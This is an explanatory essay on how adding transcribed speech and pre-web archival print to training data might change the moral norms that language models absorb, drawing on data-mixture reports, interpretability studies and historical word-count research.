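# What transcribed speech and scanned archives would teach language models about human values

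## What are these sources, and why train on more of them?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It learns to do this from trillions of words, most of them from pages that people wrote for the web. Two other large sources play a small part in training most models. One is recorded speech, such as conversations, podcasts, broadcasts and parliamentary debates, and the other is print from before the web, held in libraries and archives. People argue about right and wrong in all of these sources, but for different audiences and in different periods, so a model trained on much more speech and old print might absorb different norms. How much this would show in the assistant people use depends on how developers build it.

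### From text to assistant

Before training, software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), a ruling in a copyright suit against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes how engineers prepare a book. They select it, remove its headers, footers and page numbers, and convert its characters into a sequence of numbers, each standing for one token.

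Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, comes next. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the token that really came next would have got a higher probability. It repeats this over the whole body of text. During this stage, no one specifies which texts the model should agree with.

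Most large developers keep the details private. In the copyright suit, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing what its training mixes contained, then took it back. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, publishes everything, so its models are the best worked example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by midtraining on 100 billion more. Midtraining is the last part of pretraining, when developers add selected data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model has trained on, describes it as further training on a smaller and better mixture while the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, shrinks. Olmo 3 also gets a short extra stage on very long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

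Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo 3 first learns to imitate example dialogues, then trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally goes through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. But the base model has already trained on assistant-style text before post-training starts, because about 14 percent of Olmo 3's midtraining mix consists of synthetic instructions with answers and worked-out reasoning.

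### What the mixtures contain

A model's data mixture is the share of its training text that comes from each source. In Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, 76.1 percent comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Academic PDFs supply 13.6 percent, program code 6.9 percent, web pages about mathematics 2.6 percent, and scientific papers in their original typesetting code 0.9 percent. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04 percent. Speech and historical print are not listed separately. Common Crawl must contain some of both, since people post interview transcripts and old novels as web pages, but Ettinger and colleagues do not count them.

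The training data of newer models differs from that of older ones more in size than in kind. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion tokens, with general web documents as the largest component. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports about 8.2 trillion, from web text, code, science, reasoning data, books and synthetic text. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the model's data mixture, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of machine-rephrased text for the web portion.

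To decide how much of each kind of text to include, the Olmo team trained many tiny models, each on a different mix, and used their scores on benchmark tasks to predict which mix would do best. This sharply increased the share of topics such as science and software. The procedure doesn't select for the moral outlook of the text, so whatever norms the mix contains are a by-product.

The team also scored each web page for quality with a classifier, a small program trained to tell good text from ordinary text. The good examples were mostly chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations. The team then upsampled the higher-scoring pages, giving them a larger share of the training mixture than they would naturally have. In one example from the paper, the top 5 percent of pages goes in seven times and the bottom 40 percent is left out. An 1890 newspaper column with half its letters garbled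 or a transcript of two people interrupting each other would probably score badly, so anyone who wants more of either will have to add it deliberately.

### Speech as text

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recordings into transcripts. The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of text chosen for its clear legal status, includes a set of openly licensed transcripts. To make them, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025, *The Common Pile v0.1*) picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and ran 1.1 million of their videos, over 470,000 hours, through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program.

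*Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2024) describes a corpus of 1.1 million podcast transcripts. The researchers tried to collect every English-language episode from May and June 2020 that was still available through public feeds. They transcribed the episodes with Whisper, which also gave approximate times and tagged laughter and music. Whisper did not mark who was speaking, so they used a second program to separate the voices in 370,000 episodes, then tried to match those voices to the names of hosts and guests. They found only one speaker in 37 percent of these episodes, so a good deal of the speech is monologue. The most common podcast category was religion, mostly recorded Christian sermons.

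Human reporters write Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debate, and tidy the speeches as they go. The Common Pile includes House of Commons debates from 1918 onwards and House of Lords debates from 1999 onwards. All three collections consist of people talking to an audience. They contain hardly any conversation at home, where most people probably do most of their moral arguing.

### Archives as text

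For old print, optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image of a page into text. Training data already includes OCR text, such as the academic PDFs in Olmo 3, which went through a modern version of the process. Scanned archives would add older pages. The Common Pile has pre-1929 books from the Internet Archive and the Library of Congress, and court decisions from a project that covers 40 million pages and 365 years of American law. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) offers 242 billion tokens from the collections of Harvard Library. Google Books helped retrieve the volumes, and Microsoft and OpenAI helped fund the work.

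Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, have gone furthest. They gathered hundreds of billions of English tokens from pre-1931 books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law, and used 260 billion of them to train talkie, a vintage language model (one pretrained only on text from before a chosen date). They estimate the collection could grow to well over a trillion tokens.

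### How much there is

Comparing sources measured in hours, words and tokens requires a common unit. If people speak about 9,000 words an hour, the Common Pile's 470,000 hours contain about 4.2 billion words. At 1.3 tokens a word, a usual rule of thumb for English, that is about 5.5 billion tokens.

| Collection | Source | Published size | Tokens, roughly | Compared with Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
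| Openly licensed YouTube speech | Kandpal and colleagues | 470,000 hours | 5.5 billion | 0.09% |
| Podcasts, May and June 2020 | Litterer and colleagues | 6.6 billion words | 8.6 billion | 0.15% |
| Harvard Library books | *Institutional Books 1.0* | 242 billion tokens | 242 billion | 4% |
| Pre-1931 print used for talkie | Levine and colleagues | 260 billion tokens | 260 billion | 4% |
| Pre-1931 print within reach | Levine and colleagues | over 1 trillion tokens | over 1 trillion | over 17% |

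(The print rows overlap, because the talkie team built on the work of the Harvard and Common Pile projects.)

Old print could already make up a substantial part of a pretraining mixture, but the two speech collections in the table are too small for that. Even so, the YouTube transcripts alone contain twice as many tokens as Olmo 3 took from Wikipedia. For speech to make up a tenth of a mixture the size of Olmo 3's, a developer would need around 50 million hours of recordings. That much audio may well exist, since two months of podcasts gave 6.6 billion words, and a year at that rate would give 40 billion. But someone has to obtain the audio, transcribe it and have the right to use it.

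Adding these sources during midtraining is easier. Ettinger and colleagues save valuable but small sources for this stage, where they count for more. In a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens, the Common Pile's speech would make up more than 5 percent without repetition.

### Reasons for turning to them

The reason developers hear most often is that the web is running out. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of usable public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. If the trend at the time continued, models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 Epoch AI, the research group behind this forecast, had put the high-quality stock at only about 10 trillion tokens and expected it to be fully used by 2024. Its later work moved that date to 2028, partly because ideas about what counts as good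 data had changed.

Whether developers run short of text depends heavily on how selective they are. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl and had 9.7 billion, less than 4%, left after filtering and removing duplicates. Those documents held about 8 trillion tokens of English, far less than 300 trillion. A developer that filters this strictly and wants to train on 17 trillion tokens does have a shortage, which gives it a reason to look at speech and archives. But it could generate synthetic text instead, and the Trinity figures suggest how popular that may become.

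OpenAI was short of good English text in 2021 and transcribed about a million hours of YouTube audio to train GPT-4, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Techzine's *OpenAI trained GPT-4 on millions of hours of YouTube audio*. Fortune (2024) reports from the same investigation that Google also used YouTube videos for its own model. At 9,000 words an hour, a million hours is 9 billion words, which is more than the Common Pile's videos or the podcast corpus contain but still a small fraction of a large training mixture.

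The scale is larger for books. Anthropic bought millions of print copies, often second-hand, had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages, and used subsets of the scans in the training mixes of at least two models. 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* recounts how a reporter hid a tracking device in a shipment of books in 2026 and followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where workers also cut off bindings and scan pages. Amazon has not confirmed that the scans are for training. Its statement, which GeekWire reprints, mentions only improving "products and services".

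AI companies' bulk purchases of printed books do not amount to a turn to the archives. One bookseller, whose remark to 404 Media is quoted by FlowingData, noticed that the very large orders never included rare books without an ISBN, the serial number that publishers began to use around 1970. A Dutch antiquarian dealer received an unexplained request for 3,001 titles, most of them from 2020 and 2021. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* (Sataua, 2026) connects the request with the AI trade. Anthropic was not drawn to books for their moral views either. The court found that the company valued them for well-organised facts and for "good writing" of a kind "an editor would approve of". *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) adds that print from before 2022 contains no text written by chatbots, an advantage that a management textbook from 2020 shares with a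 sermon from 1820.

Copyright does favour very old material. Books enter the public domain in the United States year by year. When Kandpal and colleagues gathered theirs in late 2024, it covered books published before 1929, and by 2026 it covered those published through the end of 1930. Anyone may train on these books and, just as important for research, publish the dataset. A team that wants print it can freely share therefore gets plenty from the Victorians and the 1920s but far less from the sixty years between then and the web, which makes the older generations' morals easier to include.

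Levine and colleagues give the reason that bears most directly on values. They argue that today's models are all closely related because they all learned from the web, either directly or through synthetic text and the outputs of other models. Nobody can therefore tell which of their habits come from human language and culture in general and which come from "this one dataset". This is slightly overstated, since the training mixtures also include academic papers and scanned books, but most of those are recent and were written largely by people from the same social world as those who write web pages. The argument supports training on other sources to find out where the habits come from, but it gives no reason to expect that a model trained on them would have better values.

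### Norms in a text and norms in a model

The normative content of a text is what it says or assumes about what is right, wrong, proper or admirable. Some of it is explicit, like the rules in an 1859 etiquette manual. Much more is implicit. Someone who reads a thousand newspaper reports that refer to married women only by their husbands' names will have learned a rule that none of the reports states. In a podcast, a host may convey a norm by laughing at a guest's story about cheating in an exam, but the transcript records the laugh only as a tag in brackets, if at all.

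A disposition is a model's tendency to judge or act in a certain way across many prompts, so a single answer, whether shocking or decent, is not enough to show whether the model has one.

It is possible to know a norm without acting on it, as a historian of duelling can know the code of honour without wanting to duel. Training a model on more old print should improve its knowledge of past norms, so that it can better answer what a respectable father in 1900 would have told a daughter who wanted to study medicine. Now suppose a young woman asks the same model, without mentioning any period, whether she should apply to medical school over her father's objections. If the extra print changes that answer, and consistently changes answers to similar questions, then it has changed the model's disposition.

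The stage of training also matters. A base model that continues a page written in 1859 with the morals of that time is only predicting well. After post-training, the same model may add a disclaimer or decline to write the page.

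## How does a model take up norms from text?

A model picks up norms during pretraining because they help it predict text. Someone who knows what Victorian writers of household manuals approved of can finish many of their sentences, and so can a model trained on enough of those manuals.

### From predictions to norms

The simplest case is text that states a judgment explicitly. Suppose a manual contains the sentence "A wife who takes paid work neglects her home." Training on it makes the model slightly more likely to predict "neglects" after "A wife who takes paid work" and in similar contexts. One sentence has little effect, but after thousands like it, the model is likely to predict words of blame whenever this kind of text mentions a wife with a job.

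Word choice can also convey a judgement. One reporter writes that strikers "gathered" at the mill gates, and another writes that they "swarmed". A model that learns to expect "swarmed" also learns the second reporter's contempt, even if no one in the corpus writes that strikes are wrong.

A model also learns norms from what narrators leave without comment. In a story from 1870, a father might thrash his son for lying and sit down to dinner, and the narrator might then describe the soup. In a novel from 2015, the next sentence would probably be about the boy. A model that assigns a high probability to the description of the soup has learned a norm about beating children that nobody in the story stated.

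What a model learns also depends on whom its texts quote. If newspapers quote mill owners at length but describe strikers without quoting them, the model gets a lot of practice at continuing an owner's argument and very little at continuing a striker's. It may later write a good case for the owners but only a caricature of the strikers' case.

Explicit verdicts may be the least useful of these lessons. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) made three versions of an early saved copy of OLMo 2 1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3, by training it further on fables and fairy tales, on bare verdicts such as "Stealing is wrong", or on prose by Darwin. All three versions separated moral from neutral sentences about equally well in their internal states, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. But random noise in those states erased the distinction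 more easily in the version trained on verdicts, which had mostly memorised the sentence pattern. Correcting for the scale of the numbers leaves only a small gap. The version trained on Darwin also did about as well as the one trained on fables, so the result is more an argument against drilling a model in maxims than for training it on moral tales.

### An average over sources

Sources disagree, and a base model has to predict all of them. One common account treats the model as a mixture. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The paper assumes that each document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual pattern of a short biography, that governs which words follow which. The model infers from the prompt which concepts are plausible and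 averages over them to make its prediction. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to people, where the hidden variable is the writer's state, including beliefs, emotions and goals.

With sources in place of concepts or authors, the formula is:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{\sum_s w_s \, f_s \, a_s}{\sum_s w_s \, f_s}$$

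Here $w_s$ is the share of source $s$ in the training text, after any upsampling. The fit, $f_s$, is the probability of finding this prompt in that source, and $a_s$ is the probability that the source would continue the prompt with this answer. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes them add up to one.

Suppose, for example, that 95 percent of the training text comes from the web and 5 percent from an archive of old print. Suppose also that writers condemn married women's paid work in 10 percent of the web passages that raise it and 80 percent of the archive passages that do. If a prompt is neutral, meaning equally likely in both sources, the model condemns such work with probability 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.135, or 13.5 percent.

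Now suppose someone asks whether "a married lady may with propriety accept a situation". Suppose also that this phrasing is 20 times more likely in the archive than on the web. The archive's weight becomes 0.05 × 20 = 1, while the web's stays at 0.95. The probability of condemnation is then (0.95 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.80) / 1.95, or about 46 percent.

| Archive's share of the text | Condemnation, neutral prompt | Condemnation, period phrasing |
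|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5% | 46% |
| 10% | 17% | 58% |
| 20% | 24% | 68% |

(All numbers invented.)

Both the share and the cue matter, but in this example the cue matters more. For a neutral prompt to produce 46 percent, the archive would have to make up about half of the training text. Anyone who tested this model only with modern questions would conclude that the archive had barely changed it, since the figure would be 10 percent without the archive. With period phrasing, the same model would look half Victorian. The 13.5 percent is an average over answers, so the model condemns in roughly one response out of seven and does something else in the others.

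Mathematics provides a good test of whether real models respond to the share as the formula predicts. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct answer got close to half of the probability in nearly every set-up, as the formula predicts. When the false rule supplied 60 percent of the solutions, the models ranked its answer above the correct one in 72 percent of cases. This rose to 90 percent of cases when the false rule supplied 80 percent of the solutions. Random errors had somewhat less influence than their frequency would suggest. In a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), the correct answer got 59 percent against equally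 frequent random errors.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports a similar even split after fine-tuning on contradictory facts, with average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41 for the two versions in the older model GPT-2 XL. Neither experiment is about morals, but if the pattern carries over, an etiquette code that hundreds of manuals repeat in the same form would influence a model's predictions more than an equal amount of eccentric opinion.

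In Olmo 3's midtraining data, the word "Okay" opens 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning traces, which are long worked-out solutions. To test whether the word acts as a cue, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a midtraining mix and retrained the model. When they forced its answers to begin with "Chicken", it solved 37.2 percent of the problems in a mathematics test, while a model trained on the unedited mix solved 2.4 percent with the same opening.

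The effect evidently came from the kind of document in which the word had appeared and had little to do with the word's meaning. Old print contains many such markers, like the hyphen in "to-day", and any of them could make a model more likely to answer with the archive's norms, whether or not the user wants them.

Two further results from Wang and colleagues matter for adding old text. "Okay" still set off reasoning after they had removed it from midtraining, probably because the model had learned the association earlier, so cleaning up the last stage of pretraining may not be enough to remove an association. The word no longer helped when they inserted it at the third paragraph of an answer or later. By then the model had several paragraphs of other text to go on, all of which counts towards the fit in the formula.

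### Where the average breaks down

The formula needs a list of sources, each with its own answer to the question, which a real corpus doesn't provide. A newspaper archive contains both suffragist weeklies and sermons against them, but no passage on whether a mother should take video calls from home. The model will still answer that question, and it has to generalise to do so.

A model may take up norms by learning about kinds of people. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) hypothesizes that a model groups authors who share traits, infers the group from the context, and writes text consistent with that group. The paper gives the BBC as an example of a writer with a formal style and the belief that COVID vaccines are safe. If many authors combine these two traits, a formal prompt could make the model more likely to express that belief, even though the prompt contains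 no information about vaccines.

Text about one topic could therefore change answers about another. Ten thousand household manuals that never mention crime might shift a model's answers about prisons if it groups their authors with other Victorians who did write about prisons. The formula can still apply if $s$ stands for these learned groups instead of collections of documents. But then nobody can find the shares in a data sheet, and a developer who adds 5 percent of old print doesn't know which groups have grown, or by how much.

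The formula also describes base models much better than assistants. Kang and colleagues compared seven pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. For the base models, what people had written in conversations was about as predictable as the models' own output. After instruction tuning, the models' own text was far more predictable to them than people's. Kang and colleagues argue that a base model can take on whatever personality fits the context, while instruction tuning largely fixes one personality for all contexts.

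It is less clear where that one personality comes from. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and describes the view that post-training builds the assistant out of fragments of many such speakers. The assistant's values would then depend on what those fragments contain. It might learn courtesy from Victorian letter writers without adopting their opinions about servants, or it might learn both, and the mixture formula does not predict which would happen.

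In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic defend a similar account, in which a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training draws out and refines one of them. An Anthropic page on the persona selection model lists two doubts. Post-training might also give a model goals that don't belong to any simulated character, and the account might become less accurate as post-training gets longer. If so, pretraining texts would matter less to the assistant's values than this account implies.

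### Moral distinctions inside base models

All this assumes that a base model represents moral matters in some organised way. Researchers who look for such organisation usually start from moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists. It holds that people judge right and wrong by several partly separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Liberty was added later. Care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into groups. The theory is convenient for comparing old print with the web, since one can ask whether an 1890 editorial stresses authority more than a blog post does.

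The main objection to the list is that its several concerns are really one. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that moral judgement largely comes down to perceived harm. On this view, someone who condemns flag burning sees it as harming a victim, such as the nation or its dead soldiers. Other psychologists accept that there are several concerns but divide them differently. One theory treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation and lists seven concerns.

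Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five original moral foundations in seven base models and their seven instruction-tuned versions. They fed each model about 200 short scenarios per foundation and recorded its internal state at the last token. For each foundation, they averaged these states and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, such as mere breaches of convention, to get a direction in the space of internal states. They then ran Reddit posts through the models, scored each post by how far the model's internal state lay along each direction, and compared the scores with labels people had given the posts.

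In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, posts labelled with the foundation scored higher on average than a comparison group, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. These differences are real but often modest. At the lower end the groups overlap heavily, and a labelled post outscores a comparison post only slightly more than half the time. Yu and colleagues also report each result at the layer of the network where the separation was greatest, so the figures are higher than they would be at other layers. Still, the directions affect what models write. When the researchers pushed a model's internal states along a direction, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted towards that foundation, roughly in proportion to the push, in 68 of 70 cases.

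Since the base models already have these directions, pretraining must have produced them. Instruction tuning strengthened some and weakened others, with no common pattern across model families.

Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as support for the view that morality has several parts. That inference seems too quick, because a model can presumably also separate posts about cooking from posts about football, and a follower of Schein and Gray could accept that people describe betrayal and desecration in different words.

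*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), by the same researcher as the fables experiment, partly supports both sides. The study trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, for six moral foundations in three base models. It then measured how similar the probes' directions were, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In the smallest model, the average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral distinctions such as tense and topic. The foundations are therefore distinct but have something in common. The shared element could be harm, or it could just be that moral sentences are more emotional than neutral ones, which the study did not test. The study also did not find the theory's division into individual and group concerns, but with only six foundations the test was too weak to settle the matter.

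These distinctions form very early. The fables study also followed OLMo 2 1B through its first 36,000 training steps, about 76 billion tokens. By step 1,000, a probe could tell "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman", where one loaded word is enough to tell them apart. Harder pairs depend on context, such as lying to one's parents to protect a younger brother versus lying to them to humiliate him. Probe accuracy on these pairs rose between steps 2,000 and 9,000. It reached about 82 percent on types of sentence that the probe had not trained on, compared with 60 percent for a classifier that only counts words.

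By then the model had processed around 19 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of its full training. A model would therefore already be able to distinguish protecting someone from humiliating them when a developer adds old print or transcripts during midtraining. The added text could still change which acts the model associates with praise or blame, which is where 1890 and 2026 differ most.

None of these measurements shows whether a model's output would favour or oppose a value. A direction for authority lets a model identify posts about obedience, whether the writer admires or despises it.

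### Tracing answers back to documents

Another approach starts from a model's moral answers and searches the training data for their origins. Farid, Lin and colleagues did this in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They collected 26,382 English responses to moral questions and used a tool to find word-for-word matches between each response and the training text.

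Only about 3.1 percent of the generated tokens were part of a verbatim match. The matches were mostly in the reasoning, seldom in the final judgement, and were equally common in right and wrong answers. The model therefore isn't copying its judgements from existing text. It could still be paraphrasing, since a search for exact wording would miss a sermon retold in modern English.

Of the matching documents, 96.4 percent came from pretraining and over 90 percent from a single web crawl. Most of OLMo 2's training text is web text, so phrases on almost any subject would trace back there, and these figures don't show that the model learned its morals from the web. Farid and colleagues also warn that a match does not establish that a document caused a judgement.

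Their comparison of languages is more revealing, because language is about as strong a cue as a prompt can contain. If a model averaged over sources, its answer to a question in Russian should draw on Russian writers and their norms. The matching documents for Russian answers were overwhelmingly in Russian. But when Farid and colleagues analysed the reasoning of another model, Qwen 3.5 27B, weighing consequences was the dominant approach in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, while duty came first only in Hindi. Either the model had generalised one way of reasoning across languages during pretraining, or post-training had taught it one for all of them. A study of finished assistants can't distinguish between these explanations.

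## What moral norms does old print contain?

Nobody can read two centuries of print, so researchers mostly use computers to study how its morals changed. Some count moral words, and others track which words appear around a single term, such as "slavery", from decade to decade. Both methods detect real changes but miss a good deal that a reader would notice.

### Counting moral words

The simplest method is to count words from a list. Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, took 304 words and word stems from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which has a list for each of the five original foundations and another for general moral terms such as "good", "evil" and "righteous". They looked up how often each word appeared in the English books on Google Books in every year from 1900 to 2007. They then expressed each word's yearly frequency as a percentage of its peak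 and averaged these percentages across each list, so that a rare word counts as much as a common one.

| Word list | Course from 1900 to 2007 |
|---|---|
| General morality | Steep fall until about 1980, then a steep rise |
| Sanctity | Much the same |
| Loyalty | Fairly steady rise |
| Care | Slow fall until about 1960, with bumps around the world wars, then a steep rise from about 1980 |
| Authority | Fall until about 1950, rise to a peak in the late 1960s, then a sharp fall |
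| Fairness | Unreliable |

Words for loyalty, one of the group-minded foundations, rose while those for sanctity fell. Neither this nor the late return of moral language fits the familiar story in which individual rights gradually replaced duty and social order. *The impact of terrorist attacks on cultural values as expressed in books* (2024) suggests a similar return for authority, since phrases that present it as a virtue were much rarer in American books of the 1970s than in 21st-century ones.

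The use of authority words peaked in the late 1960s, most markedly for words like "defy", "disobey", "dissent" and "rebel", presumably because people were challenging authority and authors were writing about it. More frequent use of authority words therefore does not mean more respect for authority.

Wheeler and colleagues tested whether the words in each list rose and fell in use together by splitting the list randomly into halves and comparing their trends. Five lists had a reliability between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The fairness list scored −0.82, so its halves moved in opposite directions and their average means little. High reliability shows that the words in a list move together, but they could do so for reasons unrelated to morals.

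One such reason is a change in the kinds of books in the collection. Suppose moral words make up 1 percent of a typical novel or sermon and 0.1 percent of a scientific book. If science grows from 10 to 40 percent of the collection, the overall share of moral words falls from 0.91 to 0.64 percent, even though no author has changed their mind. Google Books may well contain more science as the century goes on. Wheeler and colleagues reply that this should have made moral words less common, yet some became more common. That is a fair answer for a word like "cruel" but a weak one for the loyalty list, which includes "group", a word that chemists and statisticians often use.

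Historians treat a shift towards science in the books as an error to correct, but for someone choosing training text it is partly a fact about the text, because a model trained on those books would get less moral language whatever the cause. Books published up to 1930, which anyone may freely use, predate the low point in the use of general moral words and the language of sanctity. Adding them would probably give a model more explicit talk of good, evil and purity than adding books from the 1970s.

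The language of obligation has changed too. Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) report in *The Deontic Gap* that "need to" has become 620 percent more common in Google Books since 1960, while "must" has stayed roughly level. "You need to apologise" makes a duty sound like a practical step, but people also use "need to" for steps that are only practical, as in "you need to tighten the bolt". Hart and colleagues warn that their counts cannot separate different uses of the same phrase.

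### Following a single concept

A count of moral words can't show what authors thought of slavery. For that, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used word embeddings, lists of numbers that a program assigns to words so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. They had a separate set of embeddings for each decade from 1800 to 1999, based on Google Books. For each decade they averaged the embeddings of known virtue words and of known vice words, then measured which average a concept lay closer to:

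$$p(c \mid q) \propto e^{-\lVert q - m_c \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the concept, $m_c$ is the average for class $c$, and the double bars stand for the distance between them. The same formula first classifies a concept as moral or neutral, and later assigns it to a foundation.

In the early 1800s, "slavery" lay near the border between virtue and vice. It then drifted towards vice, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. "Democracy" moved the other way, from near words for subversion to near words for fairness. The measured shifts are tiny. In the fitted trend, the probability that "slavery" counts as a virtue fell by less than one percentage point in two centuries. The scale is arbitrary, so only the direction of the shifts is worth relying on.

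Xie and colleagues tested the method by hiding each known moral word in turn and classifying it as virtue or vice. With embeddings of 1990s text, the method was right 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its scores also correlated at 0.43 with people's ratings of how pleasant some 12,000 words are, and at 0.48 with a 2013 survey on the acceptability of eight topics, including divorce and gambling. Both comparisons use modern opinions, and there is no way to survey people from 1850. Some of the historical results are also hard to believe, since the ten words moving fastest towards vice include "cheerfulness", "candour" and "seriousness".

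Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026), in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, try to tie the measurement more closely to what people think. They start from experiments in which people say the first words that come to mind. For "smoking", these include "unhealthy", "addiction" and "bad". If a word gets $T$ responses, of which $M$ are moral terms, $P$ of them positive and $N$ negative, then

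$$\text{relevance} = \frac{M}{T}, \qquad \text{polarity} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{P - N}{2T}$$

If a word gets 100 responses, 5 of them morally positive and 25 negative, its relevance is 0.3 and its polarity is 0.4. No such experiments exist from the nineteenth century, so Ramezani and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the scores from recent text, then applied it to a collection of American texts, decade by decade, back to the 1850s.

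The predictions correlated with the real scores at about 0.67 for both relevance and polarity on words held back from training. Predictions for the past can only be checked more loosely. As expected, countries and peoples scored as more morally relevant and more negative in decades when they were at war, but only by 0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations.

Over the 150 years, supernatural beings such as gods, devils and ghosts lost moral relevance, while diseases gained it. The change for diseases is hard to interpret. In moral foundations theory, contagion falls under sanctity and suffering under care, so a disease can score as morally relevant because it is contagious and painful, even if no one blames the patient. The network also uses BERT, an older language model trained on modern text, to represent words in context, so its scores for an 1850s sentence may partly reflect modern associations.

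Ramezani and colleagues were stricter about the word list than Wheeler's team. They removed "family", "mother" and "order" because these words are too often used in non-moral senses. They also moved "war" to the negative side, although the dictionary lists it as a virtue of loyalty. "Family" had helped produce the rise of loyalty in the earlier count.

### Both sides of the argument

Embeddings and reconstructions give a concept one score per decade. A score for slavery near the border between virtue and vice could mean that most authors had no strong view of it, or that some detested it and others defended it. Print from before the Civil War clearly shows that many authors held these opposing views.

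Harriet Beecher Stowe published *Uncle Tom's Cabin* as a book in 1852, and Mary Henderson Eastman answered it that year with *Aunt Phillis's Cabin*, a novel defending slavery. That July, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, told an audience in Rochester, New York, "This Fourth of July is yours, not mine." In 1857, George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, described the slaves of the South as "the happiest, and, in some sense, the freest people in the world".

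Sometimes a periodical printed both sides of a dispute. In June 1889 *The Nineteenth Century*, a London magazine, printed an appeal against women's suffrage, signed by about a hundred women. The appeal argued that emancipation had reached "the limits fixed by the physical constitution of women". The suffragist Millicent Garrett Fawcett replied in the July issue.

During the American coal strike of 1902, George Baer, a railway president whose company owned mines, wrote that workers would be "protected and cared for" by Christian men to whom God had given control of the country's property. Three years later the Industrial Workers of the World, a new union, opened its constitution with "The working class and the employing class have nothing in common."

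In 1899 Rudyard Kipling urged Americans to "take up the White Man's burden" of empire. Dadabhai Naoroji, an Indian politician and former British MP, argued in *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India* (1901) that British rule was draining India's wealth and, as the title suggests, betraying Britain's own principles.

The dissenters' opponents often use the same moral vocabulary as they do. Fitzhugh appeals to freedom and Baer to care, so a program that sorted texts by moral foundation could easily group them with Douglass and the union. The dissenters also do not always hold present-day views on other issues. Elizabeth Cady Stanton, a leader of the American suffrage movement, argued in openly racist terms against giving black men the vote while women went without it.

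How well a model learns each side's case depends partly on who could get published. But old print contains objections to slavery and empire, and even a few are enough for a model to learn that people objected at the time, without relying on modern text.

### Quotation, irony and changed meanings

Publishers sometimes printed views they opposed. *The Liberator*, William Lloyd Garrison's abolitionist weekly, ran a column called "Refuge of Oppression" that reprinted pro-slavery articles. A developer who relied on word counts would treat these articles as the paper's own opinions, as would one who labelled the whole run "abolitionist" and assumed that every page argued against slavery.

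Moral words can also appear where nobody is urging anything. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) classifies a history-book passage about the world wars as moral vocabulary in a neutral context, although the passage accuses politicians of "breathtaking recklessness". That classification is debatable, since calling someone reckless is a form of blame. Annotators have to settle such cases one at a time and can't do so with a word list.

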